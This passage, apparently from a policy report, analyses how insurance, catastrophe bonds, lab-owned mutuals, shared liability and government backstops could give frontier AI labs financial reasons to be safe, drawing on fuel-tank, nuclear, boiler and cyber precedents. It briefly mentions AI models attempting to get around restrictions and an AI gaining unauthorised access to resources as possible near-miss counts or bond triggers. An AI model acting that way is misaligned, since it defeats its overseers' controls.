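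Owners responded by closing or replacing old tanks before they leaked. Suppose an old tank has a 5% yearly chance of leaking and a new one has a 1% chance. If a leak costs $125,000, replacing the old tank lowers expected claims by $5,000 a year. A premium discount of that size would repay a $40,000 replacement in eight years. An insurer can also easily check a tank's age and construction, which change little during the year.

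Other policies had worked less well on the same problem. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, explain that small station owners could escape fines by going bankrupt, and could ignore required precautions that regulators rarely checked. An insurer collects its premium before the leak, so owners can't avoid paying it by going bankrupt afterwards.

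The Michigan result does not refute Abraham and Schwarcz, however, because owners in both states had someone else to pay for leaks. The study compares insurance that charged for risk with public cover that did not, and the public cover may have made owners careless. It shows that a well-designed price can change what firms do, but not whether Michigan had fewer leaks than it would have had if owners had paid for every clean-up themselves.

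Car insurance allows a comparison closer to the one the critics want. Between 1970 and 1998, many American states began to require drivers to buy liability insurance. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, used data from all 50 states and Washington, DC, to study how these laws affected road deaths.

They used changes in the law that led more people to buy insurance for reasons unrelated to their driving (an instrumental-variables design). Simply comparing states with many and few insured drivers could have misled them, because dangerous roads might lead more people to buy insurance. The design works only if the changes in the law were not linked to deaths in some other way, for instance because stricter policing began at the same time.

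Cohen and Dehejia found that more car insurance and "no-fault" laws both led to more traffic deaths. Under no-fault laws, injured people claim mostly from their own insurer and have less right to sue the driver who hit them. The paper's abstract puts the increase in deaths under these laws at about 6%, but NBER's *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities* puts it at about 10%. *On the Road Again*, which covers 1982 to 2006, found that states which raised the minimum amount of cover also tended to have more deaths.

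Insurance seems to have made some drivers less careful, even though they risk their own lives in a crash. Car insurers charge more after accidents, but they could not watch how each customer drove every day, the way an insurer could check the age of a tank. Requiring labs to buy insurance could also make them less careful if the insurer saw only what they chose to report. But a large lab can afford specialists to manage its risks, and an insurer with a few very large customers can spend much more on inspecting each one.

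### Boilers and nuclear reactors

Boiler insurers built their business around inspection. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and more than 1,000 people died. The following year, a group of engineers and businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. It sold inspections and insurance together and spent a good part of its premiums on the inspections. If an inspector found corrosion or a stuck safety valve, the company could refuse cover until the owner repaired it.

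Insurance alone did not end the explosions. By one widely quoted count, North America still had 1,300 to 1,400 a year around 1910, though it also had far more boilers by then. After an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, the state passed rules for boilers. American mechanical engineers published a national code in 1915 that other states wrote into law, and explosions later became rare. Hartford's standards influenced the code, so the insurer may deserve credit for discovering what worked, but a law was needed to reach owners who had not bought insurance. Nobody ran a comparison like the one in Michigan, and owners who paid for inspections may have been more careful to begin with.

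Nuclear power resembles frontier AI more closely, because it has few operators and its worst accidents cost more than private insurers can pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 therefore divides the cost of a US accident into layers.

1. The operator of each large plant buys $500 million of liability insurance from a pool of private insurers.
2. If the damage is greater, the operators of all the country's large reactors, about 95 of them, contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. They pay in yearly instalments.
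3. The two layers together provide about $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to that amount, and Congress decides what to do about any further damage.

The government originally covered the second layer. It phased this out and had operators contribute instead, which according to Trout was meant to stop them relying on public rescue. Even $16 billion might fall far short, since Japan's government put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion, twelve times as much.

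The second layer does little to reward a careful operator. If one reactor causes an accident that uses up the whole layer, its operator pays the same $166 million as every other operator, or about 1% of the total. But the layer does give operators a reason to worry about each other's safety. Friedman's proposal to make labs share each other's unpaid damages would rely on the same motive.

Nuclear operators stand to lose more from damage to their own plants than from liability claims. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, liability insurers paid about $71 million, while the clean-up cost about $1 billion. Operators insure much of this risk through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that covers damage to plants and the cost of buying replacement power during a long shutdown. Because the operators own the mutual, an accident at one plant costs them all money.

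After Three Mile Island, the industry also created its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Teams that include experienced staff from other plants visit and grade each plant about every two years, and the institute discusses the results with the companies' chief executives. The mutual requires its members to belong to the institute and considers the grades when setting premiums. A plant manager who gets a poor grade therefore faces both a financial penalty and embarrassment in front of rival companies.

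American reactors did become more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, often a sign of faulty equipment or staff error, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. The federal regulator tightened its rules over the same period and stationed its own inspectors at every plant, so insurers can take credit for only part of the improvement. The institute's members also took its grades more seriously because they knew the regulator could close a plant.

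### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurers cover risks much more like those of AI, but they have a weaker record of improving safety. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and offer discounts to companies that used them. Insurers could also update their policies every year, much faster than the government could change its rules.

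The market grew, but insurers mostly did not offer the discounts. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that most insurers base premiums on a company's revenue and industry. A hospital that spent an extra $1 million on security could therefore pay the same premium as a careless hospital of the same size. An insurer can stay solvent this way if it predicts the average claim correctly, but this pricing gives the hospital no reason to spend the money.

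Insurers struggled to do better because they could not measure security. They relied on long questionnaires that asked, for example, whether a company used multi-factor authentication, which requires another proof of identity besides a password. A company could truthfully answer yes even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. More thorough checks cost money and annoyed customers, who could go to a less demanding insurer.

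Insurers also learned less from claims than officials had hoped. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff explain that lawyers supplied by insurers often oversaw the investigation of a breach. Some of these lawyers did not want a record of which defences had been missing, because people suing the company might obtain it. That may have reduced the cost of one claim, but it also left insurers without information that could have prevented others.

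Attackers also kept changing their methods. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, rose sharply in 2019 and 2020. Insurers had not expected this and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* takes a kinder view and credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require it, along with firewalls and encryption, but say they often lack good evidence about which measures work best. The two accounts can both be right, because it is much easier for insurers to ask everybody for one simple, well-known precaution than to judge how secure a company is overall.

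Schwarcz was already a critic of regulation by insurance, and no study of cyber insurance is as conclusive as the fuel-tank comparison. Still, his account fits CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, which says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a proper way to verify customers' defences.

Cyber insurance has succeeded commercially. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham describe it as a thriving business worth $16.5 billion in the United States, and they expect AI insurance to develop similarly. Abraham also doubts that insurers make their customers safer. These views are consistent because an insurer needs to know only a group's average risk to make money from insuring it.

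### How frontier AI compares

| | Customers to insure | Record of losses | How fast the risk changes | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel tanks | Thousands of stations in one state | Thousands of leaks a year | Over decades | Usually a local clean-up |
| Cars | Hundreds of millions of drivers | Millions of crashes a year | Over years | Usually a few deaths |
| Boilers | Many thousands of owners | Hundreds of explosions a year | Over decades | A factory or ship |
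| Nuclear power | About 95 US reactors | Few accidents, many near misses | Over decades | $190 billion at Fukushima |
| Cyberattacks | Businesses of every kind | Many attacks, often unreported | Within months | Many companies at once |
| Frontier AI | Perhaps ten labs | A handful of disclosed incidents | Within months | Trillions of dollars, or extinction |

It is very hard for insurers to learn from claims when there are so few labs. To tell whether the yearly chance of a serious accident is 1% or 2%, an insurer needs about 400 years of combined experience. Only then is the difference (eight accidents instead of four) about twice the random variation. Collecting that much experience takes two weeks with 10,000 fuel stations, a little over four years with 95 reactors, and 40 years with ten labs. Telling a careful lab from a careless one would take even longer.

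Models less than six months old brought in most of Anthropic's revenue in 2026, so an annual insurance policy could outlast the models that the insurer examined before setting the price. An insurer could require a fresh inspection before covering each new model, but that might delay a release, and the lab would have to want the policy enough to wait.

An insurer with few customers can afford to inspect each one closely. For $5 million per lab, or $50 million a year, it could keep a permanent team at each of ten labs, but no insurer could do that for 10,000 petrol stations. The nuclear inspectorate works in a similar way, with experts who can recognise poor practice before it causes an accident. However, they have an easier task because reactors run for decades with much the same design. Experts also disagree much more about what makes an AI model safe than about what makes a boiler safe,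 so an AI inspector might reward the wrong precautions.

Even an insurer that inspects well has limited influence through price when the worst loss far exceeds its coverage. If it has promised to pay up to $20 billion, a precaution that cuts a disaster's damage from $5 trillion to $2 trillion saves it nothing, so it has no financial reason to lower the premium. The precaution also saves nothing for a lab that would go bankrupt either way.

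Near misses could partly replace a record of claims. A lab may see thousands of attempts by models to get around restrictions before one causes expensive damage, and an insurer could compare how often each lab catches them. The insurer would first need evidence that these counts predict real losses. As with safety-linked loans, charging more for every reported attempt would discourage labs from looking.

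## Can a frontier lab be insured against its largest risks?

In October 2025 OpenAI had up to $300 million in insurance for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. That is a fifth of what Anthropic paid to settle one copyright case.

Labs would apparently buy more if they could. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but nobody sells it. "It just doesn't exist on planet Earth," he said, as Hindustan Times reports. An insurer may gain from talk of scarcity, but Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, agrees that insurers lack the capacity for frontier labs. (Capacity is the largest loss that insurers together are willing to cover.)

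Labs also hold ordinary corporate policies, including directors' and officers' insurance. David Sacks, an investor on a White House AI task force, suggested that insurers might sometimes refuse to pay a claim under such a policy if staff had reported the underlying safety problem internally. That would give executives a strong reason to act on these reports, but also a reason to discourage staff from writing them.

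A lab can also insure itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered using a captive, an insurer that the lab owns and pays into. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some of their cyber risks. Suppose a lab puts $1 billion into a captive and later owes $1 billion in damages. The captive pays, but the lab still loses $1 billion of its own money, and no outsider has priced its risk. A captive could still help victims if insurance rules stopped the lab from spending the money on chips first. It might also bring in some outside scrutiny if it bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers.

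### Cover for companies that use AI

Most of the new AI insurance policies cover companies that use AI or build products on a lab's model. CSIS and Hindustan Times describe four of the sellers.

| Seller | What the policy pays for | Most it will pay one customer |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI model that performs worse than an agreed target | $50 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Losses caused by AI agents | $50 million |
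| Armilla | False or poor output from AI, and breaches of regulations | $25 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | not reported |

Under a policy like Munich Re's, a bank and its insurer might agree that a fraud detector will catch 95% of fraudulent payments. If it catches only 90%, the insurer pays. The insurer has to test the detector before setting a price, so a bank with a better detector can get a lower premium.

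AIUC began selling insurance, audits and certification together in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, sets requirements for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. To earn a certificate, a company's agent must reach set scores in outside tests. Every quarter, testers repeat the tests and AIUC revises the standard. To address hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), AIUC-1 calls for filters that check answers against source material and for citations that users can follow.

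*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares AIUC-1 with three other standards. The international standard ISO 42001 doesn't mention hallucinations and only requires companies to define and document how they check their systems. The report discloses that three of its many authors, including Trout, work for AIUC. It also notes that AIUC-1 is more burdensome and changes often.

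AIUC-1 contains no controls for the labs that supply the underlying models, so a certificate can show that a customer-service agent rarely invents refund policies, but not how well the lab guards its model's files.

Contracts also limit the lab's liability for many customers' losses. OpenAI's standard terms cap what a business customer can recover at the fees it paid in the previous 12 months, although OpenAI protects customers against copyright claims. If a company pays OpenAI $200,000 a year and an agent causes it $20 million of damage, the company can recover at most 1% of its loss from OpenAI. An insurer that compensates the company generally cannot recover more from OpenAI than the company could.

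Insurers could still influence labs through the labs' customers. If 10,000 companies each paid a $100,000 annual premium, a 10% discount for using a safer model would save them $100 million a year in total. The lab that made the safer model could then win more business or charge a higher price. But insurers would have to know which model was safer. According to an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, insurers are unable to judge frontier models because labs restrict access to some of them and the public tests have become too easy.

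### Silent cover and exclusions

Many companies already have some protection against AI losses under policies that never mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. If a shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injure him, the shop may be able to claim on its general liability policy. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way.

Silent cover gives a company no financial reason to use AI carefully, because the insurer never asked about AI when it set the premium. Underwriters, who decide which customers to accept and at what price, may also overestimate how careful their customers are. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of respondents at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed that policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system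 for governing autonomous agents.

Insurers faced a similar problem with cyberattacks. In 2017 the NotPetya attack led to claims under policies written without hacking in mind. By 2020 Lloyd's required property policies to state whether they covered cyber losses, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI risks from their cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The National Law Review describes three forms of these exclusions.

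| Form | What it removes when generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

In the chatbot example, the insurer could refuse to pay for the customer's injuries under CG 40 47 but not under CG 40 48. Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley proposed one for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an insurer could deny coverage because of a plaintiff's unproven allegation.

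By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. State regulators approved more than 80% of requests for AI exclusions, The Information reported in April. Insurers may not apply the exclusions they file, and AIG said it had no current plans to apply its own. Verisk is also considering exclusions for AI agents.

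Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objected to AI exclusions in a letter to leading insurers. Nick Studer, who heads its insurance business, called them a "backward step" that would increase uncertainty and disputes. Marsh said it would recommend that clients look for cover elsewhere if an insurer imposed the exclusions. If enough clients switched, insurers would have a commercial reason to price AI risk instead of excluding it.

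An exclusion makes a company bear its own AI losses, which gives it more reason to prevent them. But the company can't regain cover by testing its agents or adding safeguards, so its insurance doesn't reward those precautions. CSIS warns that many businesses will avoid AI if they can't insure it. That would reduce labs' sales and give the labs a reason to make their models easier to insure. This effect is probably small so far, because insurers have applied few of the exclusions they have filed.

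The new affirmative policies, which explicitly cover AI losses, have gaps too. Some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law, and others exclude systems that the customer cannot explain. That exclusion could rule out most advanced models. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers specialise. Munich Re, for example, emphasises models whose performance worsens over time, while Coalition emphasises deepfakes. The comparison relies largely on public descriptions, which can suggest broader cover than the contracts provide.

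### Why the largest losses are so hard to insure

Anthropic told investors that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, the National Law Review reports. Companies tend to describe risks broadly in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but insurers and brokers say much the same.

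AI losses so far vary enormously. CSIS lists C$812 for a false promise by Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. A few very large cases could determine whether an insurer makes money, and past averages are of little use for predicting them.

AIUC's own analysis suggests that incidents are becoming rarer relative to use. Between 2023 and 2025, its index of incidents doubled each year while its index of AI use grew about 4.5-fold annually, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. The data are noisy, and total incidents still quadrupled. Trout and colleagues also think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, which matters more for catastrophe insurance than their frequency.

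Insurers can sometimes price a rare disaster without much data. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers once expected about one serious incident every 400 reactor-years, while a government report from the same period estimated one every 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' figure was roughly right. But reactors change slowly, whereas the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, so it could grow eightfold during a one-year policy.

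Correlated losses are a separate problem. Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford one AI provider's mistake turning into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Trout and colleagues say three providers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. In the first column below, failures at different companies are independent. In the second, the companies are split evenly among three models, and when a model fails, all its users claim at once. As in the earlier premium example, the insurer holds enough capital to pay claims in all but the worst 0.5% of years, and that capital costs 8% a year.

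| | Independent failures | Three shared models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims the insurer must be able to pay | about $127 million | about $3.3 billion |
| Yearly cost of capital | about $2 million | about $259 million |
| Premium per company, before expenses | about $10,200 | about $35,900 |

The average loss is the same in both cases, but shared models make the premium three and a half times as high. Adding more customers who use the same three models would not help, because the largest possible loss would grow as fast as the premiums.

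Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers of AI users exclude, for now, failures of the lab's model. That would make ordinary cover cheaper but leave failures shared across users uninsured. A lab's own insurer can't exclude these failures, because they are what the lab needs to insure.

They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that. In the earlier example of a $5 trillion disaster, even the full $50 billion would pay for only 1% of the damage.

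### A plan for ordinary AI insurance

Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer AI policies worth billions of dollars per customer by 2030 if the industry cooperates, and they propose eight kinds of infrastructure. Trout's co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic and staff at insurers and brokers, though not every author endorses every claim.

| Part | What it would provide |
|---|---|
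| Incident data | A shared record of accidents and near misses |
| Catastrophe modelling | Estimates of how one failure could cause many claims, and research into containing it |
| Standards | Minimum precautions that auditors can check |
| Contract design | Common wording for what insurers cover and exclude |
| Risk selection | Audits and simulated attacks in place of a yearly questionnaire |
| Pricing | Premiums that depend on test results, safeguards and how much a customer uses AI |
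| Monitoring | Repeated tests during the policy, and later usage data from the labs |
| Claims and incident response | Quick help after an accident and an investigation of its cause |

An insurer can't enforce an exclusion for failures of a lab's model unless the customer keeps logs that show where a failure began. Customers will keep those logs only if a standard or a contract requires it, and the people who write the standard need incident data to know what to require.

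Anaesthesia is the most encouraging precedent. American anaesthetists and their malpractice insurers pooled confidential claims, worked out what had gone wrong and published safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted them. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better monitoring equipment also arrived during those years, so the claims project does not account for the whole decline.

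Insurers may not want to share claims data, because doing so also helps their competitors set better prices. Major cyber insurers did not form their data-sharing company, CyberAcuView, until 2021, more than 20 years after the first cyber policies. Trout and colleagues reply that AI data goes out of date within months, so keeping it secret is worth less. They also want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents.

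The plan mainly concerns companies that use AI, because there are enough of them to spread risk. Trout and colleagues hope it will also provide the tests and expertise needed to insure labs. They and others have proposed new ways to pay for the largest losses.

### A mutual owned by the labs

Trout and colleagues see promise in a mutual insurer of the kind Trout had already proposed, owned by the labs it insures. It could charge lower premiums to labs that inspectors found well run.

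Suppose five equally large labs form a mutual insurer to share any loss of up to $20 billion equally. Without the mutual, a lab that can afford to pay $20 billion saves an average of $200 million a year by cutting its yearly chance of causing that loss from 2% to 1%. Inside the mutual, the lab bears only a fifth of the loss, so the same improvement saves it $40 million a year and the other four labs $160 million. The mutual would have to lower the lab's yearly premium by $160 million to restore its full incentive.

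If the mutual could not measure the improvement, it would make its members less careful. But the other four labs would have $160 million a year at stake in the lab's safety, so they would have good reason to pay for inspections.

A mutual of five labs also cannot spread risk well. If a flaw in software they all used caused a $20 billion loss at each, every lab would owe $20 billion, the same as without the mutual. Trout and colleagues accept that the cover would need other sources of money. They expect a mutual to help mainly by preventing losses and making its members follow good practice.

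### Catastrophe bonds with a safety surcharge

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors instead of insurers. Investors put their money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets, and the lab pays them a yearly coupon. If a defined disaster happens, the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

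AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for frontier labs. An independent Catastrophic Risk Index would score each lab's safety, and labs with worse scores would pay a surcharge on their bonds' coupons. The surcharge could change during the bond's life, so a lab could benefit from better safeguards without waiting for a new policy.

The article assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. Investors in catastrophe bonds usually want several times the expected loss, especially when the risk is new. The proposed coupon is therefore

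2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

Suppose the lab with the best safety score pays 10% interest on its bonds and the lab with the worst pays 14%. On a $500 million bond, moving from the worst score to the best would save a lab $20 million a year, a fifth of the $100 million cost of the safeguards discussed earlier. The lab would need $2.5 billion of these bonds for the saving to cover the safeguards.

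AI Frontiers estimates that five labs paying $10 million each could together support $350–500 million of cover, and that the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years. If five labs split $5 billion equally, each would have $1 billion of bonds and could save at most $40 million a year.

The bond also needs a clear trigger, the event that makes it pay. For example, a $500 million bond could start paying when damage reaches $1 billion and pay out in full at $3 billion. If a cyberattack by the lab's model did $2 billion of damage, investors would lose half their money and $250 million would go towards compensation. AI Frontiers discusses three ways to decide whether the trigger has been met.

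| Trigger | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A court orders the lab to pay | Connects the payment to proven harm | Victims may wait years |
| Something measurable happens, such as an AI gaining unauthorised access to resources | Pays quickly | The event may not match the damage |
| AI losses across the industry pass a set amount | Nobody has to decide which lab was at fault | A careless lab shares the cost with careful ones |

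A bond could use both a measurable event and a court ruling as triggers. The event might freeze the investors' money at once, and the ruling might later release it to victims.

A lab with $200 billion in cash has little reason to buy such a bond voluntarily, because it would pay $50–70 million a year for $500 million of cover and receive an average of $10 million a year in payouts. AI Frontiers says regulators could make the bonds a condition for developing frontier models.

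Investors may also dislike losing money on the bond just as an AI disaster hits their shares. AI Frontiers suggests they could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. The article adds that weak demand would be useful information, because it could mean the danger was greater than labs or regulators assumed. But investors might also stay away because they didn't understand the bond or didn't trust the index.

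Trout and colleagues doubt that a bond market alone can price AI risk. Labs know much more about their models than investors do, so somebody still has to pay for expert assessments. AI Frontiers does not dispute this, and its proposal would require labs to publish safety measurements and accept outside audits. Catastrophe bonds also provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

### AI risk bonds

A related proposal, the AI risk bond, is meant for failures of today's AI, not for extreme catastrophes. The developer would define the failure that triggers a payout, such as repeated false medical advice. Investors would put up the money to compensate victims and set the interest rate based on auditors' test results, charging less to developers whose systems tested better.

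Letting developers choose the trigger avoids a fixed official list, which would soon be outdated. Advocates expect investors to demand higher interest if the trigger is vague or too narrow. This is probably true of vague triggers, because investors could not tell when they might lose their money.

A narrow trigger should lower the interest a developer pays on the bond. Suppose a broad definition of false medical advice gives investors a 3% yearly chance of losing a $100 million bond, while a narrow one gives them a 0.5% chance. Investors would accept about $2.5 million a year less in interest on the narrow bond, even before any premium for risk. The developer would save that money by covering less harm. A regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum trigger, but that would bring back part of the official list the proposal was meant to avoid.

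### Shared residual liability

Under Friedman's plan, the lab at fault would normally pay damages until it ran out of money, and the other labs would cover the rest. Each lab's share would depend on how risky it was, which a regulator might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. American insurers already have a similar arrangement through state funds that pay the customers of failed insurers.

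Suppose a lab has a 1% yearly chance of causing $300 billion of damage and can pay $200 billion. The other labs would owe the remaining $100 billion. One with a 30% share would pay an average of $300 million a year. Reducing its share to 25% would save it $50 million a year. If it kept its 30% share but helped the first lab halve the chance of the disaster, it would save $150 million a year.

Computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure how big a lab is, so a lab that improved its security without shrinking would get no discount under a formula based on them. The regulator could add audit results, but would then need a reliable way to compare labs.

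Labs might also take more risks if they knew their rivals would share the damage. Friedman replies that the lab at fault would still lose everything first, and that without his scheme the public would bear the excess. The other labs can notice and put pressure on a careless rival more easily than the public can. He expects them to agree on safety practices and audits, perhaps through a mutual, and would exempt these agreements from competition law if necessary.

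The scheme also depends on a court first holding a lab liable. Even then, the whole industry could not pay for the worst disasters. Five labs with $200 billion each could pay $1 trillion in total, a fifth of the damage in the earlier $5 trillion example.

### A federal backstop

Under a government backstop, labs and insurers would pay for losses up to a set amount, and taxpayers would pay some or all of the rest. The usual model is the nuclear scheme described earlier, in which reactor operators share large losses. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to require AI companies to buy liability insurance like the nuclear industry's.

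The aftermath of the 11 September 2001 terrorist attacks shows why governments step in when insurers withdraw. Insurers quickly stopped covering terrorism, but many loans required borrowers to have that cover. Trout and colleagues say the shortage halted large construction projects and grounded aircraft until the federal government intervened. Congress then created a terrorism insurance programme in 2002. Agreeing on a government backstop before an AI disaster could prevent a similar shock.

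A backstop rewards safer labs only if the government charges for it or attaches conditions. Suppose a lab has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a disaster that costs taxpayers $200 billion. A fair fee would be $200 million a year. If safeguards halved the chance and the fee fell by half too, the lab would save $100 million a year, enough to pay for the safeguards in the earlier example. If the backstop were free, the lab would receive a subsidy worth $200 million a year and would save nothing by adding safeguards.

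Trout and colleagues describe the terrorism programme as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness. But they argue that taxpayers already provide a free backstop, because a government could not credibly refuse to help after a disaster. A formal agreement would let the government demand security measures and payment in return. It could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of AI models, information that no private assessor could produce.

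CSIS supports a backstop but warns against copying the nuclear scheme too closely. Reactors are in known places under one regulator, and an accident usually begins at a single site. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies in many industries. Officials would need a way to decide which losses belonged to the same disaster, and how much the lab, its customers and their insurers should each pay before the backstop applies. CSIS therefore wants Congress to prepare a backstop in stages, starting with a national record of AI incidents.

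### A government indemnity priced by experts

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure labs directly and charge them according to risk. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm different disasters would do, and experts would estimate how likely they were in regular surveys.

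If the experts put the chance of a $5 trillion disaster at 0.1%, the fee would be $5 billion. A lab that convinced them it had halved the chance would save $2.5 billion, more than a hundred times the largest saving on the $500 million catastrophe bond. The lab would pay before anything went wrong, so it could not escape the fee by going bankrupt. The fee could also reflect the risk of extinction, although nobody would be left to receive a payout. In that case it would work as a tax on risk, a comparison Trout makes himself.

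The experts would include the labs, since they know most about their own models. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. It asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of what others will say, then pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. One part of the score is

ln(actual share who gave the answer ÷ predicted share)

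Suppose 40% of experts put the chance of a disaster above 0.1%, but the group had predicted that only 25% would. Those experts score ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or about +0.47. The rest score about −0.22, because their answer was less common than predicted (60% instead of 75%). People tend to think their own view is more common than others expect, so each person can hope to score best by answering honestly, as long as most others do the same.

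A lab could still save billions by claiming its model was safe. Trout would leave out a lab's own answers when calculating its fee and make sure that most respondents were independent experts. Labs could agree to give each other low estimates, so he would also fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers.

The survey's wording also affects whether labs are rewarded for safeguards. Trout's sample question is about how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power, so every lab using that amount would pay the same, however careful it was. To reward safeguards, the survey would need questions about individual labs, and the independent experts would need to know a good deal about each lab's work.

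Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, and the government would add more money to projects that several labs support. Under the formula he recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one lab gives $4 million, the project receives $4 million. If four labs give $1 million each, it receives $16 million, including $12 million from the government. The formula favours research that helps the whole industry, but labs could abuse it by agreeing to support each other's projects.

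Trout prefers these fees to Weil's punitive damages because a lab would know in advance what it had to pay and which risks it had to reduce. With damages, he argues, a lab might see lawyers as a less risky investment than safety work. But the fees would depend heavily on expert judgement. If the experts changed their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, a $5 billion fee would become $50 billion. Trout acknowledges that both the survey method and the funding formula need more testing.

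## What makes a lab's safety claim credible to investors and insurers?

Investors and insurers can reward a safe lab only if they can tell it apart from a careless one. Every frontier lab claims to be careful, and outsiders cannot check most of what the labs tell them.

George Akerlof analysed the same problem in used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one (a lemon) offer what an average car is worth. That is too little for a good car, so owners of good cars stop selling. The average car on sale gets worse, buyers lower their offers again, and in the extreme case only lemons are left.

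Suppose a safe lab and a careless one each want to sell a stake to investors. With full information, investors would pay $102 billion for the stake in the safe lab and $100 billion for the stake in the careless one. If they can't tell the labs apart, they pay $101 billion for either. The safe lab loses $1 billion, and the careless lab has no financial reason to improve, because it would still get $101 billion if it did. A safe lab with plenty of cash might refuse to sell at that price, which would leave investors with only the careless one.

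### When a delay can prove that a lab is safe

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence described how a signal can reveal quality that others cannot observe directly. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but if able people find it easier to earn a degree, a degree can identify them even if it teaches them nothing useful. This kind of signal separates good from bad when only the good benefit from sending it.

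A lab could send such a signal by holding back its next model until the model passes a published set of tests. Suppose a safe lab needs one month to pass and loses $1 billion in sales, while a careless lab needs three months and loses $3 billion. Suppose also that investors pay $102 billion for a stake in a lab that delays and $100 billion for one in a lab that doesn't.

| | Safe lab | Careless lab |
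|---|---|---|
| Proceeds if it delays | $102 billion | $102 billion |
| Cost of the delay | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| What it keeps if it delays | $101 billion | $99 billion |
| What it keeps if it does not delay | $100 billion | $100 billion |

Only the safe lab delays, so investors can trust a delay as a sign of safety. The careless lab now has a reason to improve, because becoming safe would leave it with $101 billion instead of $100 billion. It would therefore pay up to $1 billion for the safeguards.

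The signal works only if the financing gain is between $1 billion and $3 billion. If investors paid $0.5 billion more for a safe lab, neither lab would delay, and if they paid $4 billion more, both would, so investors couldn't tell which lab was safe. A bigger reward for safety can make the signal useless unless the signal also becomes harder to copy. In practice, the reward is more likely to be too small. The earlier estimate of what Anthropic might gain by winning back investors who shunned it was about $0.8 billion, which is less than a delay would cost even the safe lab.

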